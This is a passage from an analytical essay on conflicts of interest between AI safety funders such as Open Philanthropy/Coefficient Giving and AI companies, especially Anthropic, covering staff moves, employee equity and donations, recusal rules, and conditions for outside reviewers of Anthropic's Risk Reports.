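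Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety community. People who work together may come to think alike, and their friends elsewhere may hesitate to criticise the company. If Anthropic then goes wrong, a large part of the field will too. He answers that this job was notably better for him at Anthropic than anywhere else, and that having many like-minded colleagues is also useful. He accepts that he is still adding to the problem.

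Karnofsky is more comfortable with concentrating safety staff. He suggests that roughly eight or nine out of ten talented people who care about safety should join the most responsible company they can find, and the rest should go to companies where few people share their concerns. He thinks people do better work among colleagues who agree with them. If most of the best safety staff went to the worst companies, good behaviour would no longer help a company recruit.

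He also says that companies tend to move other staff into safety work when their safety people leave, so someone who joins a reckless company may add less than they expect. But the same could be true at Anthropic, which has plenty of applicants who care about safety. The effect of each move depends on how much better Karnofsky or Carlsmith is at the job than the person who would otherwise have done it, and neither estimates this.

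They also say little about what their old employer lost. Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking. The omission matters less because neither of them was running a large portfolio of grants by the time he left.

### Joining without endorsing

A respected safety researcher who joins a company may lead others to trust it more than they should. Carlsmith wrote his post partly to limit this effect. He says he would feel less comfortable working at some of Anthropic's competitors, but that he doesn't endorse everything Anthropic has done and won't feel obliged to defend it. He thinks he is more worried than most of its leaders and staff about AI systems escaping human control, and might push harder for regulation.

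He also describes the danger in terms few companies would use about their own products. He puts the chance that technology built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's entire future at 10% or more. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. In his view, no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and a wiser world would not allow any of them to try.

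Carlsmith reconciles this with his job much as Karnofsky does. He thinks the only acceptable reason to try to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway, and he believes some competitors would carry on whatever Anthropic did. He therefore doesn't think the company should shut down unilaterally now, but says a time may come when it should leave the race. He wishes he were more confident that it would. If he decides joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave.

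The post is useful to a careful reader, but most people who hear about the move won't read it. They will know only that a prominent writer on AI risk chose to work for Anthropic, and Carlsmith concedes that some of them will probably trust the company too much as a result.

### The argument from money

If employees who worry about AI refused their equity on principle, its value would stay with other shareholders, few of whom are likely to spend it on AI safety. Charities would also lose Anthropic's donation match. In a discussion under his post, Carlsmith guessed that many people in effective altruism should be glad that various Anthropic employees had accepted equity despite the conflict of interest, though he said this depends on how much those employees end up giving and to whom.

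Critics reply that nobody knows either of these things yet. One reader was disappointed that employees seemed to have done nothing interesting with an earlier chance to sell shares. An Anthropic employee answered that colleagues had made some very substantial arrangements, but that most were still confidential. Another reader doubted that waiting for the money was worthwhile, since dangerous AI might arrive before the donors had spent it. Because of the lock-up, nobody can settle the matter from public records before well into 2027.

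The donations may turn out to be enormous, but most of the money would come from the founders and early employees, who would have it whether or not anyone from a safety funder joined them. Karnofsky and Carlsmith probably joined too late for the more generous donation match. The argument is therefore a better defense of safety-minded employees who keep their equity than of moves from a funder to a company.

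The money also creates a problem for safety work. Karnofsky wrote in his post on the new policy that Anthropic wants outside reviewers with no connections that could bias them. He said they could be hard to find because the nonprofits that might do the job could receive large donations from Anthropic's staff.

### What only an insider can do

The work against jailbreaks is the best example of work that outsiders could not have done for Anthropic. The company had to build its filters into the systems that run Claude, keep them cheap, and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. It also had to decide whom to exempt and get the partners that offer Claude on other platforms to use the filters. Karnofsky advised on many of these questions. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the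 work involved so many teams with other priorities.

In February 2026 he was still unsure whether it had been worth it, since Anthropic had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was high. By October the case looked stronger. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei wrote that the company had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and had blocked possible attempts to misuse the models for weapons. This supports having determined safety staff inside a company, though they need not have worked for a funder.

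Other parts of Karnofsky's case depend less on insiders. Outsiders can design rules, as he and METR did, and regulators can demand evidence. Williams and Freund note that California already requires regular reports to the state on catastrophic risk, containing much the same information as Anthropic's Risk Reports.

Funders can also pay for outside pressure on companies. In Wiblin's shorter version of the interview, Karnofsky says advocates funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The change was cheap, and companies often agreed after a handful of protesters appeared. He estimates that the companies have kept about half their pledges, perhaps more, and considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. He expects AI companies to resist protests more, and thinks working out what to ask of them will take more effort. An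 insider can help with this by finding out which measures are cheap.

Showing that a former grantmaker changed a company's decision requires knowing what the company was planning before the person intervened. A dated proposal would help, as would an account from a colleague who had opposed it. The evidence would be most convincing if the decision cost the company money, because the decision would then be harder to explain as ordinary business. Karnofsky says he argued for a year for the new Responsible Scaling Policy, but there is no public account of what Anthropic would have done without him.

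Karnofsky provided one possible test in July 2025, when he said he hoped to persuade Anthropic to plan for the risk that a small group might use AI to seize power, and to put the plan in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund do not mention power grabs among the risk categories that Anthropic added in version 3.0 of the policy. If a later version strictly limits how the company's own leaders may use its models, his statement will make it easier to credit him with the change.

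## The case that these moves make philanthropy dependent on the companies

Critics of the moves say that money sways the people who move, that funders come to favour work the companies find acceptable, and that people from one social circle end up at both the funders and the companies. These claims are separate, since a grantmaker with no Anthropic shares and no friends at the company might still avoid grants that would upset donors who work there.

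Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, makes all three charges in a social media post. Bass says the Good Ventures Foundation held Anthropic stock worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, which was most of its portfolio. Bass concludes that METR's funding depends on Anthropic's success and that METR cannot judge the company's models independently, and adds that the same people move between all these organisations.

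Nobody else appears to have confirmed these figures. If they are right, a 20% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the foundation about $1.5 billion, more than Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk teams expect to grant in 2026. That would give the funder a strong interest in the price, but it isn't evidence that METR has softened a finding. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

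### Whether shares sway the people who hold them

The most detailed argument about money took place in the comments on Carlsmith's post about leaving for Anthropic. A reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity, since his work might one day lead him to conclude that training or releasing a model was unsafe. The reader thought that someone in that position should make sure they wouldn't lose a huge sum by saying so.

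Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and could do harm in two ways. Employees with shares may misjudge the evidence and think a model is safer than it is, or they may judge the evidence correctly but put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's. The conflict would be most severe if Anthropic had to consider dropping out of the AI race, because its staff could lose most of their wealth. Carlsmith thought refusing equity would help a lot, though an employee who is afraid of losing a salary may also keep quiet.

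He decided to accept the equity for now. The amount was too large to turn down casually, partly because he could donate it. He also mentioned financial security, freedom to choose later jobs, money for his own projects, and helping his family or raising children. He promised to keep thinking about it and to give up the shares if his role or the wider situation made that seem right. The weakness of this plan is that he would have to decide whether the shares were affecting his judgement after they had had time to do so.

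Carlsmith was also unsure what the general rule should be. If safety staff refused equity and got nothing in its place, they would earn far less than colleagues who make the models more powerful, and some researchers might choose that work instead. A company could avoid this by paying its safety staff the same total in cash.

An Anthropic employee with equity was less worried. The employee had considered committing all of it to charity, mainly so that the company would have at least one visibly unbiased person, but did not expect this to change any decisions. The employee could not remember ever thinking about the shares when arguing inside Anthropic for things that would cost it money. The employee added that someone who cared that much about the value of their shares would put more effort into reducing their taxes.

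The employee also argued that giving up one person's shares hardly changes an altruist's incentives, because colleagues hold far more and would give to similar causes. Rough numbers support this. At the offer price, staff pledges and the donation match total about $66 billion. If a tenth of that goes to the causes one early employee cares about, a 20% fall in the share price would cost those causes about $1.3 billion. Only $4 million of that loss would come from the employee's own gift, which is worth $20 million including the match.

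But if this is right, the problem extends well beyond shareholders. A grantmaker or charity director who hopes the money will reach a favourite cause also has a reason to want Anthropic to do well. The employee seemed to accept this and guessed that most readers of the comment were in much the same position.

Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, so an employee's failure to notice any effect is weak evidence that there is none. The employee conceded that outsiders had good reason to doubt the denial but remained confident in it. Another comment argued that because nobody can yet measure AI risk well, a decision to release a model will rarely look obviously reckless, and even honest people will easily persuade themselves that the profitable choice is right.

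The employee thought that colleagues and friends distort people's judgement far more than shares do, and that even choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco matters at least ten times as much as shares do. One commenter found it plausible that colleagues matter more, but still thought that staff should refuse the shares and make an explicit plan to resist the opinions of the people around them.

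Equity may even help a safety employee persuade colleagues to delay a release, since the employee can point out that they would all be making the same financial sacrifice. The commenter who suggested this didn't think it would persuade the public. Outsiders can't easily tell what is good for an AI company's business, and many already think talk of extinction is a sales pitch.

Karnofsky faced a similar challenge in 2024, when a commenter on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* guessed that he was among the people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky answered that selling his wife's equity was her decision, and that giving it all up could affect how the company was governed because the shares carried important voting rights. Either way, he said, his marriage meant he could not claim to be impartial.

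He also said that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, reduce the value of the equity. He didn't expect this to reassure everyone. His claim about the equity fits his later work on the Responsible Scaling Policy less well, since the new version dropped the costly commitment to pause.

Anthropic seems to worry about how the money affects its staff. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, cites an Axios report that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously that they had admitted this would not make them happy. The question may put off people who care only about money, but a candidate who wants the job can easily guess the best answer, and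 giving it does not commit them to anything.

To show that equity changes decisions, critics would need to compare people who do similar work but hold different amounts of equity. If safety staff who had sold their shares recommended delays more often than colleagues who had kept theirs, about the same models, that would be strong evidence. Even then, the people who sold might have been more worried to begin with. AI companies don't publish the records needed for this comparison.

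### Which work company donors will pay for

Money could also affect philanthropy without changing the judgement of anyone inside a company. In March 2026, Transformer predicted that Anthropic's employees would favour nonprofits that run the evaluations (tests of what models can do) used in the Responsible Scaling Policy, study alignment or write practical proposals for governing AI. It predicted little money for PauseAI, Evitable or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which are much more hostile to the race to build advanced AI. It also expected employees to pass over groups that campaign against regulation, so the prediction is that they will fund work that makes Anthropic look responsible rather than everything that helps the industry.

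Donors' preferences could spread without donors threatening anyone. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that people would stop defending a pause in public to avoid annoying possible donors. Advisers might also hold back. Suppose an adviser has one client who works at Anthropic and another who doesn't, and both would normally support the same research group. If the adviser steers the second client's money to a campaign for a pause, the Anthropic client may have to give more to the research group to fill the gap. The Anthropic client could feel that they were indirectly paying for the campaign, so the adviser may prefer not to suggest it to the second client.

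Another forum commenter expects the damage to go further, predicting that well-paid research jobs will draw people away from campaigning and that the research will reassure the public and lawmakers while the companies carry on. The commenter considers Anthropic no less reckless than its competitors and doubts that anyone can make superintelligence safe. Readers who think alignment research is useful will see much less harm in funding more of it.

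Critics have found some support in Karnofsky's post on the new Responsible Scaling Policy, where he favoured getting companies to take more measures that reduce risk without slowing them down. Transformer notes that critics see this as motivated reasoning, which people at Anthropic believe because it suits them. Companies may indeed adopt such measures more readily, but a funder who accepted the argument would still end up preferring work that companies find easy to accept.

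The prediction could come true for reasons other than bias. People who think AI development should stop are unlikely to take a job at Anthropic, so its staff would probably prefer research to protest even if they owned no shares. The donation match also favors research, since it covers gifts to research charities but not to political campaigns.

Some evidence also suggests that staff don't all give as their employers might like. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, Pho and Waldron (2026) found that OpenAI employees broke with their leaders in their political donations and sided with a direct competitor. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

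Anthropic staff had given $401,250 to four politicians' campaigns by March 2026, according to Transformer. Two of the recipients, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, are well known for supporting AI safety laws. Anthropic also supports some regulation, so these donations are little evidence of whether its employees would fund something that could seriously hurt the company. The OpenAI donations are a better test, but they are personal political donations and may not predict how staff will use a donor-advised fund.

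The prediction about charities will remain mostly untested until the lock-up ends. To confirm it, critics would need to go beyond listing grants and compare donors who have similar views about AI but differ in whether they still depend on Anthropic's share price. If the donors who still depend on it gave less to the company's harshest critics, financial interest would explain the difference better than honest disagreement.

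Funders could become dependent on the companies even if every donor had perfect judgement. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for examining AI companies increasingly rises and falls with the companies' own value. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they spent 10% a year, they would give $37 billion, or $18.5 billion if their shares lost half their value.

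According to TNW, a crash would cut the budget for scrutiny just as the need for it grew. That seems plausible if companies short of money take more risks, but a crash could also slow AI development and leave less to scrutinize. Donors who sell their shares once the rules allow will depend less on the companies, whatever they think of the groups asking for money.

### Elmore's accusation against Open Philanthropy

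Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. She says this kind of dependence has already cost her organisation a grant. In a fundraising post, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause as a policy or a subject for advocacy. She says the funder lied to her, and that she now knows the real reason was that Open Philanthropy serves Anthropic's interests. In the discussion that followed, she said the funder wanted Anthropic to win.

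The accusation is serious, but Elmore doesn't quote the reasons she was given or explain how she learned that they were false. Open Philanthropy did have ties to Anthropic in 2023, through Karnofsky's marriage and Moskovitz's investment. These ties make her suspicion understandable, but they don't show that it is correct.

No one from the funder replied in the discussion, and there appears to be no public answer to her specific charge. The closest is a general statement that a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team posted in late 2024. The team member wrote that the funder turns down most of the proposals it sees, for many different reasons, and that most public guesses about particular refusals are wrong. The team member also thought that frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions, and wrote that groups funded on Open Philanthropy's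 advice regularly supported policies that almost all of these companies seemed to oppose.

Some readers doubted that grantees criticised the companies very often, so the staff member posted a list of examples, then corrected it because it wrongly included writers at Future Perfect, a news section that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The statement also conceded that some organisations might prefer donors without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies.

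Berger has since denied a broader version of the charge. When Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, raised the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied that it definitely was not. He said it didn't have the same personal stakes as other people in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that companies should not necessarily regulate themselves. Smith also describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Both claims may be true, since a funder can be popular with a company's leaders without working for them.

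Several commenters on Elmore's post offered other explanations for the refusal. One pointed out that a funder may turn down a group it strongly opposes or one that falls just short of its standard. Another thought people simply disagreed about how the public would respond to a pause movement, how much safety work insiders could do, and how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. A third asked for figures on what PauseAI had achieved and what it had cost. Elmore answered that the disagreement was more fundamental, because many people in effective altruism assume they need to stay on good terms with AI companies.

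She named the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as other donors to her organisation, and thought its funding was more varied than that of most charities in effective altruism. Its planned budget for the year was $440,000, which a large funder could provide without difficulty.

The internal record of the 2023 decision could do much to settle the dispute. It would show who took part, whether anyone with ties to Anthropic withdrew, and whether the reasons written down at the time match the ones Elmore heard. Emails about the effect on Anthropic would support her. If an assessment from that time found the plan weak by a standard the funder had also applied to groups the companies liked, that would be strong evidence against her.

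### The same people on both sides

Shared friends and beliefs could make a funder lenient toward AI companies even if nobody at the funder owned shares in them. One forum commenter complained that too many people in effective altruism live in group houses and go to the same parties as AI company staff. A grantmaker with these social ties may avoid supporting a critic because the criticism would hurt a friend.

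The trust that appoints most of Anthropic's directors is a striking example of how small this circle can be. When Anthropic named the first five trustees in 2023, a commenter found that all of them had ties to Open Philanthropy or its close relative GiveWell:

- Zach Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy for three years, more than half of that time as chief of staff.
- Neil Buddy Shah had been GiveWell's managing director.
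- Jason Matheny had started an organisation with more than $40 million of Open Philanthropy's money.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a health charity that had received more than $100 million from the funder over seven years.
- Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy since 2012 and was married to Ajeya Cotra, who led its AI funding.

Every trustee on the original list had some connection to the largest AI safety funder. Shah's and Bahl's ties came from work on global health, where Anthropic had little at stake, and none of this shows that any of these people acted improperly.

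Recusal can deal with conflicts of interest from a marriage or a close friendship, but it works less well when everyone shares the same beliefs. If a grantmaker steps aside because of a friend at Anthropic, the decision passes to a colleague who may have read the same books, worked with the same people and reached the same view of which research matters. Transformer makes a similar point about the groups that monitor Anthropic, many of whose staff share the worldview of Anthropic's employees. If people in the same circle are all wrong about how an AI system might fail, adding another reviewer from that circle won't help much.

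Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford and a severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. He thought competitive pressure would be hard to resist unless some form of industry-wide accountability existed. Yet he said he would be very enthusiastic if Anthropic's employees spent their money on improving their own industry, because they know it better than anyone.

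Defenders of the overlap can reply that it is unavoidable in a field with so few experts. One grantmaker estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world were seriously evaluating AI safety grants by early 2026. Someone who can judge a plan for testing frontier models has probably worked with the applicants, an AI company or both. Banning such ties would leave the decision to people who know less about the subject.

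The field's small size explains the overlap well, but it doesn't make the overlap harmless. The field is small partly because one funder paid for so much of it, including the training of new researchers. Coefficient Giving acknowledged part of the problem in October 2025, when it asked other donors to enter the field and correct its blind spots. As Transformer points out, that won't work if Anthropic's employees simply ask Coefficient Giving where to give.

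The circle may also be less united than critics suppose. A commenter on Elmore's post noted that forum users had often upvoted her criticisms, including comments accusing effective altruists of being too close to AI companies. PauseAI US had also done well in the forum's vote on where to donate, though it narrowly missed a share of the money. Elmore replied that younger and less involved members liked the idea of a pause and that resistance came from the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area. If she is right, a survey of effective altruists would miss the problem, because the people who matter are the few who recommend large grants.

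A funder could test whether shared ties affect its decisions by having outside reviewers rate a sample of old applications with the names removed. If they rated critics of the companies much higher than the original grantmakers had, the funder would have reason to worry that the ties had influenced its decisions. The test would need reviewers who understand the work but have no ties to the people doing it, and in a field this small, reviewers may recognize applicants even without their names.

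## The case for allowing the moves under strict rules

If nearly everyone who can judge an AI safety grant knows the applicants, a funder that banned such ties would have few people left to do the work. People who take a middle position would let grantmakers join AI companies and company staff donate their money, as long as they declare their conflicts of interest and stay out of decisions those conflicts could affect. Coefficient Giving takes roughly this view. Its policy describes staff members' ties to the groups it funds as both a source of useful context and a risk.

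Other institutions have long had such rules. According to Stanford's *Conflicts of Interest Overview*, the university must eliminate, mitigate or manage a conflict even if there is only a perception that money might harm research. Under the *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors, reviewers and panellists* from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, people who assess applications declare their interests, and UKRI decides whether these amount to an actual conflict, a perceived one or none. It asks anyone who would find it hard to be impartial to decline the work.

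### What the rules can do

Disclosure is the least burdensome safeguard. A grantmaker who tells colleagues about a spouse at Anthropic gives them a reason to check the grantmaker's advice more carefully. But the advice may still be biased, and the colleagues can only guess by how much.

It also matters who hears about the tie. Forum users have claimed that Open Philanthropy disclosed its staff's relationships publicly until August 2017 and only internally after that. The funder's relationship disclosure policy, as one of them quoted it, mostly confirms this. From that month, Open Philanthropy generally stopped including relationships in its public write-ups of grants and took most of the old disclosures off its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It left a few online, apparently including the one for its 2017 grant to OpenAI, and said it might publish others if they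 would help people learn from its work. GiveWell still publishes some of these ties by name.

Recusal goes further, because the person with the conflict no longer takes part in the decision. It works best when the conflict concerns a single applicant. It would have been hard to use for Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president while he oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI grants. He could have withdrawn from decisions about Anthropic itself, but grants to researchers who test its models, or to campaigners who want to regulate them, could also affect the company. Withdrawing from all of those decisions would have left him able to do little of his job.

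A cooling-off period would stop a grantmaker from making a decision and then immediately taking a job at a company that gains from it. The delay makes the job less attractive as a reward, but a grantmaker willing to wait has the same incentive as before. Waiting also doesn't weaken family ties. Karnofsky's 22-month gap would have satisfied a one-year rule, but he was still married to Anthropic's president.

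AI also changes a lot in a year, and most people need a salary during that time. California, where Coefficient Giving is based, generally voids contracts that stop people from taking a new job, so the funder might not be able to enforce the one-year rule on staff who leave. It could more easily restrict new staff, for example by keeping a grantmaker who came from OpenAI away from grants that concern OpenAI for the first year.

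Selling shares removes the direct financial stake, but the company may not allow a sale when one is needed. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that she would have sold her OpenAI equity sooner but had only occasional chances to do so. OpenAI also didn't let her donate the equity, put it in a donor-advised fund or give it to another employee. Instead, in September 2021, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of it. The pledge greatly reduced what she could gain personally, although a fall in OpenAI's value would still have cost the charities she meant to help.

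An employee can avoid this problem by refusing equity from the start, but the pay gap Carlsmith worried about remains, and so does the influence of a salary and colleagues.

### Coefficient Giving's policy, clause by clause

Coefficient Giving's current summary of its conflict-of-interest policy is very similar to the last one it published as Open Philanthropy. The full internal policy may be stricter than either summary.

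| Clause | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Actual or perceived conflict between private interests and official duties, with examples such as a spouse who is an executive at a grantee | Same definition, without those examples |
| What grantmakers disclose | Family, partners, close friends, sources of financial support, prior employers, mentors and mentees, and any other relevant interest | Same |
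| Who reviews it | The legal team, with the leadership and sometimes the grantmaker | Same |
| What happens next | The legal team draws up a list of "material conflicts" that requires certain steps | The legal team recommends steps |
| Recusal | One possible step | Same |
| Gifts | Staff should refuse them if they politely can, and must disclose any worth over $50 that they keep | Same |
| Outside pay | Needs approval in advance | Same |
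| Nonprofit boards | No clause | Discourages board seats, especially at grantees, and suggests observing instead |
| Investments | No trading in companies on a restricted list or on inside information; index funds are exempt | Same |
| Other conflicts | Staff should tell the legal team as soon as they can reasonably foresee one | Same |

Coefficient Giving changed the wording from steps that the policy "requires" to steps that the legal team "recommends". This looks like a weakening but may be only a rewording, because the same clause later still refers to "required" steps.

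Neither version makes recusal automatic, even for a spouse. The legal team considers how strong the conflict is, how biased or unfair the decision might be or look, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The last factor is awkward in a small field. If only two people at the funder understand a proposal and one of them lives with the applicant, the legal team has a reason to keep that person involved.

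Coefficient Giving's policy gives staff a good reason to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The organization promises never to hold excessive disclosure against anyone, and it can treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue.

Neither summary mentions job talks with a possible grantee or one of its competitors, and grantmakers have to list past employers but not prospective ones. That leaves only the general duty to disclose. Such moves do happen. Ajeya Cotra, for example, is now on the technical staff at METR, the kind of group that safety funders support. METR's published list of supporters doesn't name Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete.

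### Which groups take company money

The groups that receive grants have their own rules, and METR's have become much stricter. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. It added that it was usually stricter in practice and had turned down donations to stay impartial.

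METR now says it cannot accept donations made "by or at the direction of" frontier AI company employees. The words "at the direction of" matter because many employees will give through donor-advised funds, where the account provider formally makes the gift. The rule may still allow employees' money to reach METR through pooled funds that support it, such as Longview Philanthropy's, because an employee could give to one without choosing METR as the recipient.

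METR also accepts a large amount of free access to the companies' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its work would be harder if they withdrew this access.

A group like METR gives up a lot of money when it refuses donations. It tries to hire people who could otherwise work at frontier AI companies, and Barnes wrote that fundraising limited its recruiting to some degree. The new rule excludes it from what may become the largest source of money for AI safety.

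Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, thinks AI companies should pay for the work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks for a fair market price. It won't accept payment that depends on the results, or other grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also recuses staff with a financial interest in the company being evaluated. These rules keep the price of each evaluation separate from its findings, but Apollo still has a reason to want repeat business.

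Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and builds tests of what models can do, does paid work for AI companies. Its *Funders* page lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026. The page doesn't give the contracts' value and may omit any under $30,000. When choosing partners, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, which it says will give it more to spend if AI becomes more important.

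Company money is probably not Epoch AI's main source of income. Epoch AI lists about $47.8 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. A group can therefore be fairly independent of AI companies and still rely heavily on one foundation.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer and places reporters in newsrooms. As of March 2026, it refused contributions from frontier AI companies and personal donations from their employees. But Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* drew attention to the foundations that fund it, including Coefficient Giving, and to its fellows at Time, Bloomberg and The Verge. Semafor called these funders critics of AI, whereas Elmore accuses Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic, so a charity that takes Coefficient Giving's money can expect complaints from both sides.

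The Tarbell Center has also shown that a charity can refuse money from an intermediary. In September 2026 it returned the $28,650 it had raised through Manifund because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who once ran FTX's sister trading firm. The decision had nothing to do with AI companies, and the sum was small. Refusing millions from a fund that pools employees' donations would be much harder.

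Transformer promises in its *Editorial standards and ethics* to disclose the relationship whenever it reports on its funders or interviews someone who works for them. In March 2026, it found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from staff of frontier AI companies.

### Who may review Anthropic's Risk Reports

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets conditions for the outside organisations that review the company's Risk Reports. The organisation, the people who carry out the review and anyone above them in the reporting chain may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic defines this as a family or romantic relationship or a shared home, so a close friend of someone at the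 company could do the review. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, by contrast, have to disclose close friends.

The conditions also don't mention donations from Anthropic's staff. Suppose a nonprofit spends $20 million a year and gets $8 million of it from Anthropic employees. If it owns no Anthropic shares and its reviewers have no relatives, partners or housemates at the company, it meets the specific conditions, even though it could lose 40% of its budget by angering its donors. That share would also have been within METR's old limit of half.

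Anthropic could still reject the nonprofit under a broader condition that reviewers should have incentives to be candid. The company's example of a team without those incentives is one whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. A group that gets 40% of its money from those companies' employees is a less clear case.

Karnofsky recognised the problem when he introduced the policy. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees "could be a major source of donations" for possible reviewers. He didn't expect government agencies to want to comment publicly on individual companies, but he thought there were credible candidates.

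A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the same conditions, which still don't cover employees' donations, though the trust that now approves reviewers could object to a reviewer that relies on staff money. A review is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if a report both covers models that can greatly speed up AI research and omits important information from its public version. Karnofsky wrote that the capability threshold should ideally have been somewhat lower.

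METR has already provided one good example of a reviewer disagreeing with Anthropic. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had seen non-public material from Anthropic and still published its criticism. In May, METR (2026) released its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The review covered only one section of the report, but METR did not soften its main conclusion to please the company.

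More companies will soon need outside reviewers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a law signed in Illinois in July will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance with the law from January 2028. They will also have to publish summaries of the audits. AVERI, which supported the bill, works on methods for auditing AI companies. Its head, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. A rule that excluded everyone who has worked at an AI company would exclude him and much of what he knows about how such a company works.

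### A job offer during a grant decision

Suppose a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving has spent two months assessing a $5 million grant renewal for a nonprofit that tests AI models. The nonprofit has just published a harsh review of one company's safety claims. A manager at that company then asks the grantmaker to discuss a job.

The grantmaker's list of conflicts may not show a problem, since the company is neither a past employer nor applying for the grant. The general duty to disclose applies once the grantmaker can reasonably foresee a conflict "concretely arising". People could disagree about whether a first chat over coffee meets this standard, but a formal interview surely does.

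The grantmaker can go to the legal team without telling their manager first, which makes it easier to admit to thinking about leaving. But the manager and the other approvers need to know about the conflict to judge the recommendation properly. Coefficient Giving makes grantmakers responsible for telling them when an investigation or renewal begins. The public summary is unclear about what should happen if a conflict arises partway through.

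If the company offers a paid work trial, the grantmaker needs advance approval under the rule on outside pay. An ordinary job offer doesn't seem to trigger that rule, even if it includes shares worth millions, because the grantmaker receives nothing until they have left. The investment rules don't help much either, because they restrict trading and the grantmaker has no shares in the company to trade yet.

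Once the grantmaker discloses the talks, the legal team has to choose a remedy. Telling the approvers may not be enough, because they won't know which way to correct for the bias. The grantmaker might want to cut the grant to please a future employer, or might support it too strongly to prove their independence. Recusal avoids this guesswork, but the replacement will still inherit two months of notes and perhaps a draft recommendation from the person who withdrew.

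The legal team must also decide how many other grants the recusal should cover. Paul Christiano's government job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation offers a comparison. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment to its board, it said he would recuse himself in that job from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, whichever company made the model.

The wider recusal makes sense because a bad result for another company's model could help OpenAI. Christiano also has past ties to a competitor, since *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* names him among the first trustees of the trust that now approves Anthropic's reviewers. But the government loses his help with work he knows well. The announcement also doesn't mention any recusal at OpenAI, where his committee reviews the safety of models that his government colleagues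 may be testing.

If Coefficient Giving followed the same approach, a grantmaker in job talks with an AI company would withdraw from every grant for testing AI models until the talks ended. That would deal with the risk that they might favour the company by weakening a different evaluator or helping one that mainly tests its competitors. It could also delay a lot of funding, because each grantmaker directs so much.

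Nothing in the public summary requires a grantmaker who takes the job to wait before starting. They could recommend rejecting the renewal on Friday and start at the company on Monday. Coefficient Giving could reopen the decision, and a dated record of the job talks would help it decide whether to do so.

The nonprofit has the least protection. METR's ban on donations from company employees wouldn't help here, because the nonprofit's money comes from Coefficient Giving. Anthropic's conditions for reviewers wouldn't help either, because they apply to the reviewing organisation and its staff, not to the person at a foundation who recommends grants. Coefficient Giving generally keeps disclosures internal, so if it rejects the renewal, the nonprofit may never learn that the grantmaker was interviewing with the company it had criticised.

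## Whether the moves change which grants are made

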